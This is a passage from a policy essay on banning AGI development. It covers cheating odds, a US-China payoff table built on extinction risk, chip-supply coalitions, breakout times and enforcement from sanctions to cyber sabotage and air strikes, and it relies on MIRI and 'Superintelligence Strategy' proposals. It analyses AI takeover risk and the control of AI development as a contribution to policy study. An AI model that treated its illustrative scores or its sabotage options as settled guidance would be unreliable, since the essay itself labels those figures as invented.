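chance that nobody succeeds = (1 − annual chance per actor)^(actors × years)

If a dozen actors each have a 1% chance per year of building an AGI despite a ban, the chance that none succeeds in 20 years is about 9%. For CFCs, a 1% annual risk of cheating per company would be an excellent record. For a 90% chance of 20 years without an AGI, each actor's annual chance of success could be at most about 1 in 2,300, or about 1 in 190,000 with a thousand actors. These percentages are invented, but they show why the number of capable actors matters so much more for an AGI ban than for the other bans.

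However, a single forbidden training run might not produce an AGI. A violator would probably need many experiments and several large runs, and might be caught at any stage. If the compute ceiling were also set far enough below what an AGI would require, the ban could survive several violations, as the CFC ban did, at least until better training methods eliminated that margin.

A margin would also help only if someone noticed early violations. The rise in CFC-11 emissions went unreported for about six years, and the Soviet biological programme went unproven for 14. Inspectors found Syria's bombs almost 13 years after it joined the convention. By contrast, a hidden site with 80,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in one year.

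## Would states agree to a ban, and could they stop a violator in time?

Whether the United States and China would agree to a ban, and how far they would go to enforce it, depends heavily on what their leaders believe about AGI. Leaders who expect AGI to give their country lasting superiority over its rivals have a strong reason to build it first. They lose that reason if they expect to lose control of it, though they may still fear that a rival will be less careful. Enforcement would have to be quick, because a country with a million-chip data centre could exceed even the highest proposed compute ceiling in about a month.

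### Two beliefs about AGI

Suppose each country either builds an AGI or holds back, and score each outcome by its value to the United States. If both hold back, nothing changes and the score is 0. Being the only owner of an AGI is worth +100, and an AGI in China's hands alone is worth −100. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses cancel out and only the cost of the race remains, −10. An AGI that kills everybody scores −1,000. If p is the chance of that happening once anyone builds one, then

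score = (1 − p) × score if the AGI stays under control − p × 1,000

The table uses four values of p. The scores are invented, and China's table would be the same with the countries swapped.

| What the two countries do | No risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States builds | +100 | +45 | −10 | −450 |
| Only China builds | −100 | −145 | −190 | −550 |
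| Both build | −10 | −60 | −109 | −505 |

If AGI carries no risk for its owner, the United States does better by building it, whether or not China does. It gets +100 instead of 0 if China holds back, and −10 instead of −100 if China builds. China reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and get −10 although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built.

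A 5% risk of extinction doesn't change the choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that some government might be reckless enough to take that bet. But they think the real risk is far higher, and that anyone who built a superintelligence with today's knowledge would die along with everybody else. If the risk is close to 100%, every outcome except mutual restraint scores about −1,000, and nobody gains by building.

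At 10%, the United States does better if neither country builds than if it builds alone, but if China builds, the United States does better by building too. Each country therefore wants to do what the other does. Some heads of AI companies seem to be in this position. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and report that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because the race would go on without him.

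The change comes at about 9% only because, in the table, extinction is ten times as bad as owning the only AGI is good. For a leader who thinks extinction is a thousand times as bad, the change comes at 0.1%. Racing might also make an accident more likely. If it raised the risk from 10% to 20%, the score when both countries build would fall to −208, and the United States would do better not to build even if China did.

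### What detection adds

When the risk is 10%, reliable inspections can reassure both sides. By the scores in the table, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China is secretly building is below 11%. At a 50% risk, that threshold rises to 91%. Leaders who are more frightened of AGI can therefore accept much weaker inspections.

When the risk is 0% or 5%, reassurance isn't enough, because each country would want to cheat even if it knew the other was honest. The others have to stop the violator as well as notice the violation. Suppose they succeed with probability d and then impose a penalty worth −50. For a country that sees no risk in AGI,

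value of cheating = 100 × (1 − d) − 50 × d

This is negative only if the others would stop more than two-thirds of violations. At a 5% risk, they would need to stop about 47%.

The United States is ahead of China in AI. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead as a drawback of their draft agreement, whose compute ceiling is so low that China could legally build almost anything the United States could. A milder deal that slowed both countries equally would preserve the lead, but Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would not accept being fixed in second place forever. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring China to a mutual deal.

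### The case that a ban is attainable

Yudkowsky and Soares think states would keep to a ban if their leaders understood the danger. Leaders sometimes risk war, but they do not deliberately destroy their own countries, and even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. Few leaders who doubted the danger would want to defy the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain if those countries all said they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives.

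Scher and colleagues add that governments could support a halt even if they don't fear that AI will escape human control. They might want to prevent mass unemployment, keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, or avoid a crisis in which one power attacks another to stop it from gaining an overwhelming advantage. Scher and colleagues would phase in the agreement, starting with transparency and limited commitments, so that neither government would have to trust the other completely at the start.

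This case depends on persuading a few powerful people, and some evidence suggests they are at least listening. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at everything. Xi Jinping told President Trump in November 2026 that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three American policy specialists who visited China in the spring argued there that loss of control is one of the most consequential risks of the age. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) called for the two countries to collaborate on that risk.

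A leader can say that AI should stay under human control and still believe that his own engineers will keep it there. To accept the argument for a ban, he would have to doubt that. Miotti wants governments to act before another warning shot, but the history of arms control suggests that they may not act until one comes. Governments tightened nuclear inspections only after they discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb.

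### Reasons to reject a ban

The most obvious objection to a ban is that it would delay enormous benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. If he is right, many people whom the new treatments could have saved would die during a ban lasting several decades. Supporters reply that specialised medical AI would remain legal and that the other benefits would only be postponed, but people who are ill now may die before those benefits arrive. Whether the delay is worth it again depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

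Others fear what governments would do with the power to enforce a ban. The investor Peter Thiel told *The New York Times* in 2025 that people usually propose world government as the answer to existential risks, and that he feared a totalitarian one. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft creates some authoritarian risk. Its executive council would at first include only the United States and China, giving two governments great influence over what everybody else may build.

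They reply that carrying on as now is riskier still, because a government or company with a controllable superintelligence would need neither voters nor workers. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of concentrated power, but a weaker one to the fear of surveillance. How intrusive surveillance became would depend on what had to be monitored. Counting chips in large data centres would hardly affect ordinary people, but finding every cluster of 16 chips, or every researcher with a forbidden idea, might affect many of them.

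Distrust may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Each government would expect the other to cheat, and Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that inspections can expose military secrets. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that the two countries should start talking early because AI is harder to verify than missiles. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, finds little evidence so far that China is interested in calls for the two countries to manage AI together.

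### How long could America stop alone?

In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

The American lead may have grown since then, though by how much is unclear. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models months behind. In September 2026, Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He has an obvious interest in claiming a large lead. If he is right, an American halt would now give two or three times as much time as the 2025 estimate.

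However, a halt could gain more or less time than the lead in months suggests. Chinese companies learn from American models, so their progress might slow once there was nothing new to copy, but they would also have longer to obtain chips.

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that same September, Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

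Qian thinks no lead would feel large enough, because people who worry about China can always point to some other advantage. They cite its engineers, but of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. They also cite its electricity, which doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. If Qian is right, a wider American lead won't bring a pause any closer, because people will still argue that America should get ahead first.

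### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

At the September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Neither agreement limits AI development. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on safety, which Trump called "morally binding". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former negotiator of national-security agreements with companies, notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.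 The accord does not require anyone to stop or slow a training run.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own.

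This was only a spoken understanding, and no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work in practice. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

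Trump also said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super", although he had previously insisted that regulation would help China. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) adds that he was open to moderate rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

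Trump's remarks best fit the first two columns of the payoff table, and perhaps the third to a lesser extent. Bessent said more clearly that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the race, in which America "must stay ahead". The administration had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit, and China was threatening to retaliate.

Congress may become more sympathetic to a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that humanity might not keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than people. Democrats are poised to take over the House and the Senate, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. But Trump could veto a bill,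 and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate.

### Binding countries that stay out

A ban could start without every country's signature. MIRI argues that a coalition including the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands could keep everyone else from obtaining advanced chips or the machines that make them. Outsiders could not rent the coalition's chips either, because inspectors would monitor how members used them. Outsiders would also have no good replacements for their existing chips as those wore out.

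MIRI would combine this with rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's supervised data centres for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. The import bans are partly meant to protect the coalition, since companies in member countries might otherwise lose business to less careful foreign competitors and lobby their governments to leave.

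Some researchers might move abroad to continue working, so the MIRI draft's ban on helping forbidden research would apply to members' citizens and companies anywhere in the world. Researchers who broke the ban could face arrest even after emigrating. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to do safer research, so that a country outside it would have to offer higher pay to hire them.

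Countries that already host large data centres, such as Malaysia, are a more urgent problem, because their governments could seize the chips. MIRI considers it vital that countries with many chips join, and expects that most could be persuaded because they depend on trade with the United States or China. Trump has said that he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he followed through, fewer chips would end up outside US control.

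MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that refuse to join. North Korea is an odd example, because it built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The coalition's control of chip supply would work well under a high compute ceiling, because it is much easier to withhold 300,000 chips from a country than 300. But an outsider could reach MIRI's ceiling with only about 320 H100s running for three months.

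MIRI concedes that better methods could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research. That estimate may be optimistic. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the cluster needed for a given capability shrinks a hundredfold in a little over four years. The coalition would therefore have to slow research into better methods as well as the supply of chips.

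### How quickly could a violator break out?

Breakout time is the time a violator needs from an open or detected violation to the forbidden result. For a training run, it is roughly

breakout time = time to get chips + time to prepare them + time to train

A country that already has a working data centre can skip the first step. Its engineers would only have to stop serving customers, load the training software and data, and start training. The table assumes 40% utilisation. The preparation times are guesses for a violator that has trained large models before.

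| Starting position | Before training can begin | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100-equivalents, in use | Days | 42 minutes | 29 days |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, in use | Days | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 100,000, switched off, with the fast cables removed | Weeks or months | 7 hours | 10 months |
| No chips, but a willing supplier | Months, or up to two years with a new building | Depends on the number bought | Depends on the number bought |
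| No chips and no supplier | Many years | Depends on the number made | Depends on the number made |

For a country in the last row, even China's slow progress towards making its own EUV machines is discouraging.

Nobody knows how long a violator would need to build an AGI after passing a compute ceiling, which is a good argument for a low ceiling. If danger began at 10^27 FLOP and the ceiling were 10^24, inspectors who noticed a million-chip site cross the ceiling would have almost a month to stop it, or ten months if the site had 100,000 chips. If the ceiling were also 10^27, they would have no time left once the site crossed it. A violator whose researchers had obeyed a research ban might need longer, because they would have to run the experiments that the ban had prevented.

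The violator could save some time by starting from an existing model. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will go to pre-training by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024, while the share for post-training rises from 5% to 55%. Much of post-training looks like ordinary use of a model, so inspectors might spend the first few weeks unsure whether anything was wrong.

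International bodies have rarely acted this fast. The IAEA's board took 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council after finding it in breach of its safeguards agreement. In that time, a million-chip site could complete about 15 consecutive runs of 10^27 FLOP each.

The MIRI draft is meant to slow a member's withdrawal by requiring it to spend 12 months helping inspectors neutralise its large clusters. Other countries could still act against it afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and lets the departing state keep its equipment. But a government leaving to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to cooperate with the inspectors, so the MIRI clause would mostly give other countries an early and unmistakable warning.

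### Leaving the chips in place or destroying them

The surest way to lengthen breakout time is to destroy the chips. A violator would then have to buy or make new ones, and the coalition would control the factories. Replacing the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would cost about $630 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Destroying the chips would also hurt online businesses at least as much as a general shutdown would.

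If the chips stay, businesses can go on using them, and the coalition has something to offer new members. However, the breakout time would then be days plus the length of the training run. Every member would know that the others could restart just as quickly. This might discourage cheating, since a violator could not expect to be the only one developing AGI for long, but it might also tempt a nervous government to restart first.

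Destroying chips wouldn't fully remove this problem. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling similarly expected countries that had given up their nuclear bombs to keep plans for rebuilding them quickly, so that any crisis could start a race to rearm. A hidden stock also becomes more valuable when other countries have none. A country with 80,000 secret H100s would be a minor power in a world with 20 million others, but it would have a year's head start if the others had been scrapped.

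Chips can also pile up during a ban. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose warned that if hardware kept improving during a pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended, because developers would immediately use all the accumulated computing power. The MIRI draft addresses this risk by banning better chip designs and allowing a cap on production. The lenient drafts contain no obvious safeguard against it if they let companies keep building data centres for permitted uses.

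As a compromise between keeping and destroying the chips, inspectors could leave them running but remove the fast links between groups of servers. A violator would then have to find and install thousands of cables and switches before starting a large run. That might add weeks or months to the breakout time, at much lower cost than destroying the chips. But it would do little to enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because even a group of 128 chips can pass that in under eight months.

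### From sanctions to air strikes

Under the MIRI draft, a country or company that moves towards superintelligence would first face sanctions, then cyberattacks on its project, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article XII recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against such a project's facilities if other methods fail. The timings below are rough judgements.

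| Response | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Months or years | The violator may finish first |
| Cutting off chips and spare parts | Years, as chips fail | No immediate effect on installed chips |
| Cyber sabotage | Hours or weeks, if prepared in advance | Usually temporary |
| Strikes | Hours or days, if the location is known | Could start a war |

Sanctions work best as a threat, before anyone has broken the agreement. Sanctions on China would also hurt the countries that imposed them. Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively, as GZERO Media notes, and China still controls much of the world's supply of rare earths. Salib's proposal to threaten China's trade would have to overcome this problem.

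The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iran's forbidden enrichment programme around 2009 and 2010. It wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran soon replaced them. A data centre offers more targets, such as its power supply, cooling and training software. Quietly corrupting the training could waste months of work before the engineers noticed. But the attackers would need to gain access beforehand, and a violator that expected them could disconnect the site from the internet.

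Yudkowsky and Soares say that enforcement may require military force, and they would accept even a war if a violator chose to escalate. They want governments to make this clear in advance so that nobody miscalculates. They cite the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

That precedent is less encouraging than they suggest. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks, and Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret after Israel bombed Osirak. A government that survived a strike on its data centre might likewise move its remaining chips somewhere harder to find. Still, chips are expensive and delicate, and a strike that destroyed 100,000 of them would set a country back years if the coalition refused to sell it more.

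Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China, the two countries most capable of building an AGI, have thousands between them. A leader of either country would bomb a data centre in the other only if he feared the AGI more than nuclear war. Threats of force are therefore most believable if leaders see AGI as a danger to everybody, which is the same belief that would make them want a ban.

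### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Wang, before he joined Meta, propose a way to restrain a race without a general ban. They predict that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each government would expect this and so hold back. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

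Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort strike data centres. To contain such a conflict, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments build large data centres away from cities, allow some inspection, and make clear how they would escalate. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because states could not verify it.

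Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it would have to attack first, to stop a rival from acquiring something that had not yet harmed anybody. The rival might not believe the threat, might disperse and protect its data centres, or might treat sabotage as the start of a war.

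In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that governments may not know when a rival is close to superintelligence. DeepSeek had just surprised many people in Washington by how much it could do with relatively few chips. A government that underestimated its rival's progress would act too late, while overestimating it might lead to a needless attack.

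Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect knowledge. They argued that large AI projects employ many people and are hard to keep secret from a determined intelligence service, and that rivals could watch for one especially dangerous step, when AI systems take over AI research. Detection is plausible for a company with thousands of employees and a gigawatt data centre, but much less so for a small military project.

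A treaty and the threat of sabotage could support each other. A treaty would give governments clearer grounds for action, because an unregistered cluster or an expelled inspector is better evidence than a rumour about a breakthrough. The threat of sabotage would make secret projects less attractive. But neither would make it safe to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.
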